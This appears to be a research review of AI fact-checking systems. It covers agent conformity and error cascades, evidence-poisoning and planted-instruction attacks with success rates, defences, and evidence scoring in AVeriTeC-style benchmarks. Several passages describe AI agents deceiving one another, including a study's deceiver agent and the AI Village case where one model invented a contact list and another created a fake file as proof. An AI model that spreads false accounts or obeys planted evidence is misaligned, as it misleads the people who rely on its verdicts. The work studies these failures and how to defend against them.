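Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tested how other agents' opinions, given without evidence, affect a model's answers. Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions on logic, facts and common sense. Each model answered alone, then saw the answers of six simulated colleagues in short lines such as "I go with (B)", and answered again.

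In the mixed condition, three colleagues gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave the same answer, either right or wrong. The table shows how often the models abandoned a right answer and how often they corrected a wrong one.

| Model | Abandoned a right answer: mixed | All six wrong | Corrected a wrong answer: mixed | All six right |
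|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| All four | 15.6% | 62.9% | 32.7% | 51.5% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. When six other agents were wrong, the share of right answers that models abandoned rose by 47.3 points, but when six were right, the share of wrong answers that models corrected rose by only 18.8 points.

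The choice of baseline exaggerates the gap. In the mixed condition, the right answer already has three votes and no wrong answer has more than one, so the votes favor the right answer before the comparison starts. The final rates, 62.9% and 51.5%, are closer together. Qwen almost always followed the group, whether it was right or wrong. The other three models were still easier to mislead than to correct, but as Qu and colleagues point out, the questions they first got wrong were probably harder.

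Agents that start with different wrong answers can also converge on the same one. When a model started with a wrong answer and all six of its peers agreed on a different wrong answer, it adopted theirs 56.8% of the time, compared with 20.7% when the peers' answers were mixed. Someone who saw only the final answers would find more agreement and might take it as a sign of accuracy.

Job titles such as "team leader" had a smaller effect. Adding one to a mixed group raised the share of abandoned right answers from 15.6% to 20.6%. As more colleagues received titles, the models followed them more often, and the increase was about the same whether those colleagues were right or wrong. Naming one agent in a pipeline "senior fact-checker" may therefore give it influence without making it more accurate.

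### One false account in a group

Agents in a fact-checking pipeline often hold different evidence because each has researched a different part of the claim. They have to share what they know, and they can't always check what the others report. Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Distributed*, studied this with groups of five agents and 120 short stories in which people move objects. In one story, a turnip goes from a green pantry to a blue box, then to a green bottle and back to the pantry. Each agent knew about only some of the moves, but together they knew enough to work out where the object ended up.

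Each group had five agents running on the same model, either GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5. They voted privately, shared what they had seen, and then discussed it for three rounds. In half the runs every agent was honest. In the other half, one agent that had seen the last move gave a false account of it. Yan and colleagues did not count that agent's vote in either condition.

Honest groups reached a correct majority in 72.50% of runs, while groups with one deceiver did so in 14.17%. Grok groups did best when every agent was honest and worst when one was not, a drop of 79.17 percentage points. In about half of their failures, groups with a deceiver reached a majority for the false answer, and in the rest they reached no agreement.

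In every discussion, a second agent had also seen the last move and reported it honestly. The remaining three agents mentioned the two accounts about equally often, but they accepted the false one in 70.7% of their statements and the true one in 25.4%.

About 85% of the final gap between honest and deceived groups was present once the agents had read one another's accounts, before discussion started. Discussion then strengthened whichever answer was ahead. It raised the share of correct majorities by 10.83 percentage points in honest groups and the share of false majorities by 15.83 points in deceived ones.

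In a further test with GPT-5.5, the agent with the key evidence left before the discussion. The other four still found the right answer in 93 of 120 runs when it left without saying anything, but in only 37 when it left a false account behind. Across the runs with a false account, 273 honest agents still referred to that account in the last round, and 197 of them accepted it. Removing a bad source from a pipeline halfway through may therefore achieve little if other agents have already written its claim into their notes.

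Yan and colleagues also added three observers with no evidence of their own. When the observers joined the discussion, majorities for the false answer fell by 90%, but correct majorities became rarer too. This may still be a good result, because an honest agent often couldn't disprove the false account, and a group that can't tell which agent to believe should abstain.

### Drift and cascades

A group of agents can agree on a false claim without a deceiver or misleading evidence. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured how eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters changed their stated confidence in a claim after receiving another agent's. The 45 claims included 15 common falsehoods, such as the idea that goldfish have a three-second memory.

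In classical models of group opinion, each member moves towards the average of its neighbours, so under standard conditions the group's average belief stays the same. Language models often shift in one direction whatever they hear. If every round of conversation adds a small amount to the average, the result is:

belief after T rounds = starting belief + T × shift per round (up to 100%)

A group that starts at 30% and gains 2 points a round reaches 90% after 30 rounds, although nobody has offered any evidence.

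Dhayalkar used the measured shifts to simulate groups of 10,000 agents. Groups built from four of the eight models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 4 billion) usually ended up believing the false claims. Real groups of twelve agents gave similar results. After eight rounds, the average belief in false claims was 73% for the largest Qwen model and 79% for Gemma 3, but only 14% for Llama 3.1 8B. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model rejected the false claims, but its confidence tended to fall in general, and its groups also ended up doubting a true claim.

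In the real groups, changing who talked to whom moved the final belief in false claims by at most 11 points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. These agents exchanged opinions without evidence, and the experimenter set their starting beliefs. A fact-checking agent, by contrast, could look up the research on goldfish. The results are best read as a warning about small models that discuss a claim for many rounds without returning to the sources.

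The connections between agents matter more when a single error enters a team with a fixed division of work. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six popular frameworks for building such teams, giving each team one false statement at the start. In five frameworks, every agent ended up repeating or relying on that statement, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

In two frameworks where a coordinator directs the other agents, an error that started with the coordinator spread to the whole team. When the error started with a worker, average spread was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. The orchestrator that writes the final report has a similar position in the research systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined.

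Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a formula like those for infectious diseases. If an agent hears the error from k others, and each has a chance β of passing it on, then:

chance that the agent adopts the error = 1 − (1 − β)^k

In teams whose agents talk to one another directly, β, the chance that an agent adopts an error it hears from one colleague, is estimated at 0.37. If the agent hears the error from three colleagues, the chance rises to 75%, even though all three may have got it from the same place. This is the same mistake as counting copies of a news story as separate confirmations.

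Errors also get harder to correct over time. The team had produced one round of work based on the error when someone intervened at the second step, and an average of 3.9 rounds by the sixth.

### Different models and private first answers

Reid and colleagues recommend mixing models and hiding each agent's answer from the others until all have answered. They don't measure the effects of either remedy in their report, but the experiments give some idea of what effects to expect.

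Mixing models helps a little at best. In CARP, GPT-4o and Claude together scored 0.6 to 1.3 points higher than GPT-4o alone when they had to search for evidence. When they were given gold evidence, the gain was at most 0.6 points, and on two-article claims the pair scored slightly lower than GPT-4o alone. A mixed group can still accept false evidence. In AI Village, a public experiment where agents from several companies share a group chat and files, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts in mid-2025. When o3 asked Claude Sonnet to look the list up, Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

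Having agents answer privately first prevents the kind of conformity that Qu and colleagues measured, because an agent can't follow answers it hasn't seen. It doesn't help with misleading evidence, though. In the rumour experiment, the five agents wrote their reports separately and still accepted most of the rumours.

Private votes also fail when each agent has only part of the evidence. Before the agents in the object stories shared what they had seen, more than 75% of their votes were "unknown" and no group had a correct majority. A pipeline could try to get the benefits of both private votes and shared evidence by recording each agent's verdict first and then sharing the evidence without the verdicts. None of these experiments tested this.

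Telling agents to reason more carefully is a weak remedy. In the multiple-choice experiment, it made models less likely to change their answers but no better at judging when they should. Models facing six wrong colleagues abandoned 63.9% of their right answers. Asking them to reason step by step cut this to 36.5%, but also made them less likely to accept a correction. Asking them to reconsider at the end cut it to 41.2%, but also reduced corrections under six right colleagues from 52.7% to 33.4%.

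Checking the evidence itself helped more. Hu and colleagues had a separate model decide whether each post, if accurate, would establish the rumour or only make it seem plausible. The system warned the judging agent when the posts promoted a claim but none established it. This warning raised four models' accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 points on a mixture of rumours and other claims.

The check can miss good claims because it looks for one post that settles the matter and can't combine evidence from several. It found such a post in only 38.8% of the feeds about claims that weren't rumours, compared with 6.3% of the feeds about rumours. A pipeline that rejected every claim without direct support would reject many good claims along with the bad ones. It would do better to search again or abstain when the check raises a warning.

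### Tracing a claim through the discussion

An agent can't easily tell whether a statement in its notes comes from a source or from another agent's guess. Xie and colleagues built a filter that keeps track of this. It sits between the agents and handles each message in four steps:

1. It splits the message into single claims and compares each with a record of claims it has already confirmed.
2. It lets through claims that follow from the record, and blocks those that contradict it.
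3. It treats the rest as uncertain. Depending on the setting, it checks all of them, checks only those from influential agents, or passes them on with a warning.
4. It returns blocked claims to the agent that wrote them, with the reasons, and asks for a new version.

The researchers tested the filter on data analysis, mathematics and general knowledge. The table compares its three settings with self-review, in which each agent checks its own message before sending it. The middle column counts results that were usable and free of the error, because a filter could keep errors out by stopping all work.

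| Method | Error kept out of the result | Usable result without the error | Tokens per such result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Filter, uncertain claims passed with a warning | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Filter, influential agents checked | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
| Filter, all uncertain claims checked | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |

The setting that used the fewest resources provided most of the benefit. Two other kinds of guard kept the error out in 76% and 79% of runs but produced usable results in only 16% and 11%, respectively.

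The filter is of little use unless it blocks the false claims it identifies. When Xie and colleagues let it identify errors without blocking them, it kept the error out in only 3.1% of runs, about the same as having no filter. When it judged whole messages without splitting them into claims, it kept the error out in 40.0% of runs, with large differences between runs.

The filter checked uncertain claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. A fact-checker working on breaking news has no such reference, so more claims would stay uncertain. If a false claim entered the record as confirmed, the filter would also block the truth as a contradiction. MERMAID's memory of earlier evidence carries a similar risk.

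### Deciding which votes to check

A newsroom might reserve careful, expensive checks for claims on which its agents disagree. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) calculates when this works. In its model, nine judges vote yes or no, and each is wrong 20% of the time under ordinary conditions. In 10% of cases, a shared failure, such as a bad source, makes most of them wrong. A verifier that errs 2% of the time can replace the majority's verdict with its own.

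The table compares ways of choosing which quarter or so of the cases to check. Close votes here are those of 5–4 or 6–3.

| | Judges wrong 80% of the time in a shared failure | Judges wrong 90% of the time in a shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Final errors with no checks | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| Final errors with random checks | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Final errors with checks on close votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
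| Final errors with checks where they help most | 7.93% | 6.73% |
| Unanimous votes that are wrong before any check | 10.00% | 24.28% |

Checking close votes works as well as any rule based on the vote when shared failures are milder, but it does worse than choosing cases at random when they are more severe. If each judge is wrong 90% of the time during a shared failure, about 95% of these failures end in a wrong majority of 7–2 or larger. Checking only 5–4 and 6–3 votes misses all of those cases. The checks go to ordinary disagreements instead, where the majority is often right. The best rule in this case is to check unanimous votes first.

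The verifier also has to avoid being misled by the same evidence as the judges. If bad evidence fools it every time, checking every verdict in the milder case gives an error rate of 11.80%, slightly worse than checking none. The verifier therefore needs to search for other sources or trace the existing ones to their origin, because rereading the same pages is a poor check. Removing copies beforehand would show how many separate sources the judges had read.

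Summarizing votes before passing them on can also cause errors. Suppose the nine judges work in three groups, and the numbers voting "true" are 2, 2 and 0. Two groups have a majority for "true", so a lead agent that receives only the group verdicts will accept the claim, although five of the nine judges rejected it. In the milder case, passing on only the verdicts raised the error rate from 11.57% to 12.42%. Passing on each group's vote count avoids the problem and adds almost no overhead.

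Krishnamaneni chose these error rates for the calculation, and a real pipeline's rates could be quite different. A newsroom could estimate its own rates by having people check a sample of verdicts from every vote split, including unanimous votes.

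## Evidence planted to deceive the checker

Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can plant false evidence where a fact-checking agent may find it, without access to the checker's software. The attacker may want a false claim to pass or a true one to fail. Some planted pages present falsehoods as ordinary reporting. Others contain instructions addressed to the model, such as an order to ignore all other evidence.

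### Exposure and changed answers

*Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised consumer-protection investigation from March 2026. The investigators invented a fitness tracker called the Apollo-9 and spread fake reviews and rankings of it online. Several chatbots then listed it among their top recommendations. Google's AI summaries similarly repeated Lily Ray's fake Google update within a day. These tests changed a shopping recommendation and a news summary, but neither shows a planted page changing a fact-checker's verdict.

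There is much more evidence that AI systems read unreliable pages than that those pages change their answers. ChatGPT cites Grokipedia, for example, and all four AI search tools that Allaham and Diakopoulos audited cited AI-written text. But a citation doesn't show what the answer would have been without the page. Testing that requires running the same check with and without the planted evidence, and the experiments that do this use controlled collections of documents.

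### Reversing a checker's verdicts

He and colleagues ran such an experiment on DEFAME, which plans its searches as it goes, and InFact, which writes its questions in advance. They also attacked a simple checker that searches only for the claim as a whole. For each system, they took the roughly 270 AVeriTeC claims that it had correctly supported or refuted, and added false texts to its collection of evidence. They then measured:

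attack success rate = correct verdicts turned into the opposite / correct verdicts before the attack

Each claim had an average of 823 genuine evidence items, so planted text equal to 1% of the clean evidence is about eight items. The table compares Fact2Fiction with PoisonedRAG, an older attack that targets only the claim as a whole.

| Planted text | Attack | Simple checker | DEFAME | InFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
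| 1% | PoisonedRAG | 42.4% | 33.5% | 35.8% |
| 1% | Fact2Fiction | 43.4% | 42.4% | 46.0% |
| 8% | PoisonedRAG | 57.4% | 42.4% | 45.3% |
| 8% | Fact2Fiction | 65.7% | 63.6% | 59.9% |

Splitting the claim gave some protection against the older attack, because questions about parts of the claim led to genuine pages that the attacker hadn't countered. Fact2Fiction also targets the parts, which removed most of that protection. With 1% planted text, DEFAME and InFact did about as badly as the simple checker.

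An attack can also do damage without reversing a verdict, such as by changing "refuted" to "not enough evidence". With 1% planted text, Fact2Fiction changed 55.8% of DEFAME's verdicts and 65.3% of InFact's to a wrong label of any kind. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a crude attack that only repeated or denied the claim reversed 15 to 20% of the two systems' verdicts, however much text it added. He et al. don't report how often the verdicts changed when the systems were rerun on clean evidence.

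The share of planted text in the evidence a checker retrieves is a poor predictor of how many verdicts an attack reverses. At the 8% level, PoisonedRAG supplied 84% of the text that DEFAME retrieved but reversed only 42% of its verdicts. At the 1% level, Fact2Fiction supplied 25% of the text that InFact retrieved and reversed 46% of its verdicts.

The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. When DEFAME ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash or DeepSeek-V3 instead, Fact2Fiction reversed about 25% of its verdicts with 1% planted text and about 46% with 8%. The tests also put the false texts directly into a saved collection, so the results don't account for the difficulty of getting a page to appear in a live search.

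### Agents that choose their own searches

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that doesn't use the checker's explanations. From each of four datasets, they took 100 claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly, and they planted up to five passages per claim. Across 11 models, five planted passages reversed an average of 86% of verdicts when the checker read five passages. When it read ten, at least half of them genuine, the average was 75%. The five passages cost the attacker less than a dollar in model fees.

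An agent that wrote its own queries and could search repeatedly did no better. The attack succeeded on 88 to 94% of claims, depending on the dataset, and the agent did worse than GPT-4o with a single search on three of the four datasets. The setup made the agent's task hard, though, because each search returned only five passages and five were planted for each claim, so planted passages could fill the results.

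Extra searching did help in a larger collection. Bi and colleagues mixed pages praising invented brands with 72,039 genuine web pages and asked agents for shopping advice. Two models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 27B, endorsed fewer invented brands when they could search and open pages themselves than when they were given the top pages from one search. Searching for themselves made them only slightly better at recognising why the false evidence was unreliable.

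Planted evidence also deceives a model more often when the model knows little about the claim. In a separate test of Wu and colleagues' attack, GPT-4o gave the attacker's verdict on 52% of the claims it had judged correctly both from memory and with clean evidence, and on 98% of the claims for which it had answered "not enough information" both times. Claims about breaking news are closer to the second group.

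*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) used invented events, people and websites so that agents could not rely on memory. The agents had up to 100 rounds of searching and reading to answer 587 questions about a collection of 15,476 articles. Putting one false article at the top of the first search results lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, although several true articles contradicted it. The agents seldom searched further when sources disagreed, and they remained confident in their wrong answers.

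### Newer models

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on 44 requests for recommendations on health, finance, law and consumer technology. The researchers put manipulated results into the agent's first search and counted how often its answer endorsed the attacker's product or service. The rate averaged 13.4%, ranging from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash.

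On Gemini 3 Flash, the attack succeeded 39% of the time with one planted source, 55% with two and 77% with three that seemed to agree independently. Repeating one source had almost no effect. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern in the experiment on reprinted lies. Removing exact copies would therefore do little against an attacker who plants several different pages.

A model that resists manipulation on one subject may not resist it on another. GPT-5.4-mini endorsed the attacker's target in only 0.8% of the main cases, but recommended 17 of 18 invented add-ons for AI assistants. The newer GPT-5.5 recommended 16. Claude Sonnet recommended none, but it also dismissed OpenClaw, a real AI assistant, or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases with clean search results. A fact-checker that behaved this way would reject true claims about unfamiliar things.

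Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, provide a closer test because they measure verdicts rather than recommendations. They gave each checker three documents about each of 638 claims and replaced one, two or all three with planted ones. The table shows how often GPT-5.4 chose the correct one of six labels, averaged over four kinds of attack.

| Method | No planted documents | One | Two | Three |
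|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judgement | 50.2% | 40.9% | 24.2% | 8.3% |
| SAFE, which splits the text into facts | 49.2% | 24.5% | 16.7% | 4.2% |
| RAFTS, which argues both sides | 51.7% | 18.2% | 15.6% | 13.2% |
| STEEL, which assesses evidence in stages | 53.9% | 41.4% | 32.8% | 17.8% |

Splitting the claim made the checker more vulnerable in this test. Every method received the same three documents, whereas in Fact2Fiction's tests sub-questions could lead to genuine pages that a search for the whole claim missed. SAFE also lost more accuracy than direct judgement when both ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The large drop for RAFTS partly reflects the strict scoring, since many of its wrong labels were close to the right one. Its drop on DeepSeek was much smaller.

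The separate studies don't show how much newer models have improved at fact-checking when some of the evidence is planted. Wu and colleagues and He and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, and the tests of newer models used different attacks and tasks. But GPT-5.4, a recent model, lost much of its accuracy when one document in three was false.

### Whether to publish explanations

A fact-checker's explanation shows both readers and attackers which evidence decided the verdict. Fact2Fiction obtains the explanation before it creates any false evidence, and uses it in two planning steps. With 1% planted text, removing one step lowered the attack's success by 1.5 points against DEFAME and 2.6 against InFact, while removing the other lowered it by 7.8 and 12.4 points. With 8% planted text, removing either step lowered success by between 3.0 and 6.6 points. No test removed both steps together,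 so the total advantage could be larger.

Keeping explanations secret would still leave checkers open to attack. Wu and colleagues' attack works without the explanations, and an attacker can often find the genuine evidence with an ordinary search.

Publishing explanations also helps people notice when an attack has worked. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's o1-mini labelled a claim "refuted", but its explanation rejected the planted passage and agreed with the genuine evidence. A reader who saw only the label would have had no reason to doubt it. Readers can also open a cited page and see that it comes from an unknown site.

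Pages planted after a newsroom publishes its fact-check can't change the article, but they can change the answer of a chatbot that checks the claim again whenever someone asks. Such a service could save the evidence behind its earlier verdict and have a person review any reversal. That would address the risk more directly than hiding the reasons for a verdict, and readers could still check the work.

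### Defences and their costs

The 2026 survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* calls current defences against manipulated evidence insufficient. He et al. tried two simple defences against Fact2Fiction with 1% planted text. One gave the checker a reworded version of the claim that the attacker had targeted. The other filtered out retrieved texts that were unusually similar to one another.

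| Defence | DEFAME: reversed | DEFAME: any wrong label | InFact: reversed | InFact: any wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 55.8% | 46.0% | 65.3% |
| Rewording the claim | 39.4% | 56.1% | 39.4% | 59.9% |
| Filtering similar texts | 26.0% | 47.2% | 26.6% | 47.5% |

Rewording had little effect. The filter prevented about 40% of the reversals, but nearly half of the verdicts were still wrong. The filter itself may have caused some of these errors, because genuine reports of the same event also resemble one another. The experiment didn't test the filter on clean evidence, which would have measured this effect.

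Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, did measure how well their own filter, GLAD, removes planted sentences. GLAD assumes the opposite, that planted sentences stand out from the rest. From 20 retrieved sentences, it discards the ten that least resemble the others in meaning and vocabulary. This removed 70 to 86% of the planted sentences, while discarding ten at random would be expected to remove 50%.

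On LIAR-RAW, planted text lowered one checker's F1 from 0.271 to 0.140, and the GLAD filter raised it to 0.236. With clean evidence, the filter changed F1 by at most 0.012 across the tests. The researchers planted false text only in the checker's training evidence and tested it on clean evidence. The checker was also an older kind of classifier, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would handle a planted page during a check. The attacker didn't know about the filter. If planted sentences outnumbered genuine ones, GLAD might discard the genuine ones.

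Software that looks for unnatural writing misses most planted text, because language models write fluently. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a fake-news detector flagged 53 of 2,000 planted passages and 2 of 2,000 genuine ones. The best of several general detectors of unusual text correctly classified 68% of passages in an even mix of the two, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

Judging each passage separately and taking a majority vote raised the success of the ADMIT attack against GPT-4o by an average of 21.3 points. A genuine passage often contains only part of the proof, so when judged alone it tends to produce a verdict of "not enough information", while a planted passage seems to settle the claim. Grouping similar passages before the vote reduced the attack's success but didn't stop it.

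Separating the final decision from the raw documents, as STEEL does, can protect a checker from planted instructions. When two of the three documents in Wang and colleagues' test contained such instructions, GPT-5.4 was right on 7.5% of claims by direct judgement and 53.3% with STEEL. STEEL didn't have this advantage when documents stated falsehoods without giving instructions. On clean evidence with DeepSeek, it used about 45% more tokens per correct verdict than direct judgement.

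Telling the agent to be cautious helps some models much more than others. The table shows how often four of Bi and colleagues' agents endorsed an invented brand after seeing planted evidence for it. Even calling the brand "worth considering" counted as an endorsement.

| Model | Plain assertion: no warning | With warning | Apparent corroboration: no warning | With warning | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
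| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 17.2% | 51.6% | 33.3% | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 33.3% | 46.8% | 42.9% | 28% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 10.9% | 35.9% | 18.8% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 59.4% | 54.7% | 65.1% | 46.8% | 18% |

Across the ten models tested, the warning increased how often the agents found independent evidence about the brand, from about 2% of cases to 17%. It also made every model's answers slightly less useful. With the warning in place, letting models reason at length before answering lowered endorsements further, from 30.1% to 21.3% for Kimi K3 and from 43.3% to 23.5% for Qwen3.8 27B.

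Limiting a search to trusted sources should exclude many pages that an attacker can create, but none of these experiments measured how well this works. Wu and colleagues left out publishers' names and dates, which a real checker could use to judge a passage. Even when nobody is attacking, a short list of sources can exclude the page that settles a claim, as it would in the Connery case. Such a list also fails when a trusted site repeats a planted story. A checker could instead search widely but abstain when its verdict would rest only on unfamiliar sites, though it would then leave more true claims undecided, especially in the first hours of a news story.

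## How benchmarks score verdicts and evidence

Plain accuracy scores only the verdict, so a checker can get full credit with bad evidence or none. A checker that answers "refuted" every time is right about the Connery letter without looking at it. A pipeline might also find a page saying that Connery disliked computers and conclude that he would never have written to Steve Jobs. Its verdict would match the journalists', but readers would learn nothing about Scoopertino, and the same reasoning would have rejected a genuine letter.

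FEVER dealt with the problem by requiring particular Wikipedia sentences as evidence. That works less well on the open web, where many pages can settle a claim. *Ev2R* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2024) gives the example of a claim that Dr Fauci advised against outdoor masks in a recent press statement. One checker might refute it by showing that somebody else made the statement, and another by showing that the statement said something different.

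### The conditional score

The AVeriTeC competition covers claims in text, and the 2026 AVerImaTeC competition covers claims that combine text with images. Both count a right verdict only if the evidence is also good enough, a rule that Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues, in *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, describe for the 2024 contest:

score = claims with the right verdict and an evidence score above the threshold / all claims

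The evidence score for a claim is the share of the annotators' facts that the system's evidence also contains. Here is the calculation for five invented claims:

| Claim | Verdict | Facts covered | Evidence score | Counts at 0.5 | Counts at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| B | right | 2 of 5 | 0.40 | no | yes |
| C | right | 0 of 3 | 0 | no | no |
| D | wrong | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | no | no |
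| E | right | 2 of 3 | 0.67 | yes | yes |

Four of the five verdicts are right, so accuracy is 80%. With the 2025 AVeriTeC threshold of 0.5, only A and E count, and the score is 2/5 = 0.40. With the AVerImaTeC threshold of 0.3, B counts as well, and the score is 3/5 = 0.60. Results from the two competitions are therefore not directly comparable.

The score shows that a correct verdict and adequate evidence appeared together, but not that the evidence led to the verdict, because a model could have memorized the verdict and attached documents to it afterward.

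### How Ev2R works

Since 2025 the competitions have used Ev2R to score evidence. It relies on a language model as a judge:

1. The judge splits the reference evidence, which human annotators collected, into single facts.
2. It checks whether the system's evidence supports each fact, using only the two texts and no outside knowledge.
3. It calculates recall = supported reference facts / all reference facts.

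The reference evidence for a claim that sliced onions cure colds contains two facts. Experts found no scientific basis for the remedy, and studies suggest that onions have some health benefits but don't cure colds. A system that finds only the first has a recall of 0.5, which isn't above the 2025 threshold. Its verdict therefore gets no credit, even though the fact it found is enough to answer the question.

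Akhtar and colleagues designed a fuller score. It also measures precision, the share of the system's facts that the reference evidence supports, and combines it with recall into an F1. A separate classifier then reads the claim with the system's evidence and states its confidence in the correct label. The final score is the average of the two:

Ev2R = 0.5 × F1 + 0.5 × confidence in the correct label

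The competitions score evidence only on recall, so that systems don't lose points for adding useful background. The organisers score only the first ten items of evidence for each claim, to stop systems from submitting huge amounts of text.

### Weaknesses of the evidence score

A system can find good evidence that the annotators didn't. One claim in AVeriTeC says that Nigeria is the world's fifth-largest recipient of money sent home by emigrants. The reference evidence ranks the country seventh, and one system found a source that ranks it sixth. Both refute the claim, but the judge marked them as a mismatch. The full version of Ev2R includes a classifier to reduce this problem, so using recall alone brings it back.

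Retrieved evidence often seems to be relevant to a claim but to cover little of the reference evidence. In *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) report on 198 samples of evidence that people rated from 1 to 5. The raters gave 79% of the samples a 4 or 5 for relevance to the claim, but gave 41% a 1 or 2 for coverage of the reference evidence.

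The judging model also makes mistakes. Akhtar and colleagues tested it by altering evidence and measuring the change in recall. Removing large parts of the evidence lowered recall by 59.5%, as it should. But shuffling all the words into nonsense lowered it by only 6.0%, and swapping words for synonyms, which should have changed nothing, lowered it by 11.3%.

Scoring on recall alone creates two more gaps. A system loses no points for adding false statements to correct ones. The judge also reads only the submitted text, not the cited page, so an answer written from memory can earn credit even if the page doesn't support it.

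### The 2025 competition

The 2024 competition scored evidence by matching words. That method gave high marks to evidence stating that new teachers in the UK earned £21,500 in 2010 and £22,000 in 2018, although the reference figures were £21,588 and £23,720. Ullrich and Drchal add that competitors could raise their scores by submitting duplicate evidence.

The organisers calculated the old score for most of the 2025 systems too. The table also gives the average human rating of how well each system's evidence covered the reference evidence.

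| System | Old score | Evidence recall | New score | Coverage, rated by people (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC CTU | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 3.6 |
| HerO 2 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 2.9 |
| SANCTUARY | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 2.9 |
| FZIGOT | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 2.9 |
| EFC | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 2.7 |
| Checkmate | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 2.1 |
| Baseline | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.20 | – |
| OldJoe | – | 0.39 | 0.15 | 2.4 |

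The baseline, a smaller and faster version of the original HerO, scored highest under the old method. AIC CTU came fifth of seven under that method but won under the new one. The win surprised Ullrich and Drchal because of their system's middling old score and because it had ranked only fourth while teams were still developing their entries. A similar version came third in the 2024 competition, and Ullrich and Drchal attribute part of the rise to the change in scoring method.

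The new ranking is probably better. In 2024 the automatic scores barely correlated with people's ratings of the evidence. In 2025 their correlation with ratings of coverage was about 0.4, where 1 is a perfect correlation, and the raters also put AIC CTU first. But most of the raters belonged to competing teams, and Akhtar, Aly and colleagues warn that the sample was small.

The conditional score gives no credit for a correct verdict if the evidence is inadequate, so AIC CTU's score of 0.33 doesn't mean that two-thirds of its verdicts were wrong. The teams averaged 0.16 on numerical claims and 0.30 on claims about events, a gap that the organisers attribute partly to Ev2R.

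### Claims with images

Cao, Deng and colleagues (2026) extended Ev2R to images in *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*. The AVerImaTeC test set has 352 claims. If the text of a piece of evidence matches the reference and the reference also contains an image, the judge rates the similarity of the evidence image to the reference image from 0 to 10. A rating below 8 cancels the match.

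HUMANE, the HerO 2 team, won with a score of 0.5455. ADA-AGGR came second with 0.5369, a difference of three claims, and the baseline scored 0.1136. The table breaks down the scores by correct label.

| Correct label | Claims | HUMANE | ADA-AGGR | AIC CTU | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuted | 275 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Supported | 49 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.29 |
| Not enough evidence | 21 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.19 |
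| Conflicting evidence | 7 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Because 78.1% of the claims are refuted, a program that always answers "refuted" has an accuracy of 78.1% but a macro-F1 of 0.22. Its conditional score is zero if it submits no evidence.

The conditional score still rewards a bias towards "refuted" in systems that search well. A system that always answered "refuted" and found adequate evidence for 60% of the refuted claims would score 0.781 × 0.6 = 0.47, enough for third place. A system also loses little by never abstaining. The winner scored zero on the 21 claims that lacked evidence, and the baseline scored highest on them. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for a newsroom that wants a checker to abstain when evidence is lacking.

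The judging model was also less reliable with images. When two people rated the coverage of the same evidence, their scores correlated at about 0.50. The judge's scores correlated with people's at 0.31, and at only 0.06 for HUMANE's evidence. HUMANE submitted only text, which people often found sufficient even when the reference evidence included an image. People still gave HUMANE the highest average for coverage but put AIC CTU second, ahead of ADA-AGGR, though each team's average comes from just 25 claims.

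### Leakage

A test can also give a checker information it wouldn't have had when the claim appeared. In April 2020 Facebook removed posts saying Covid-19 had been manufactured in a laboratory, and in May 2021 it allowed them again because the idea had begun to attract serious attention. Lu and Setiawan (2026) use this case in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* to show how a model can reach a verdict by knowing what happened next.

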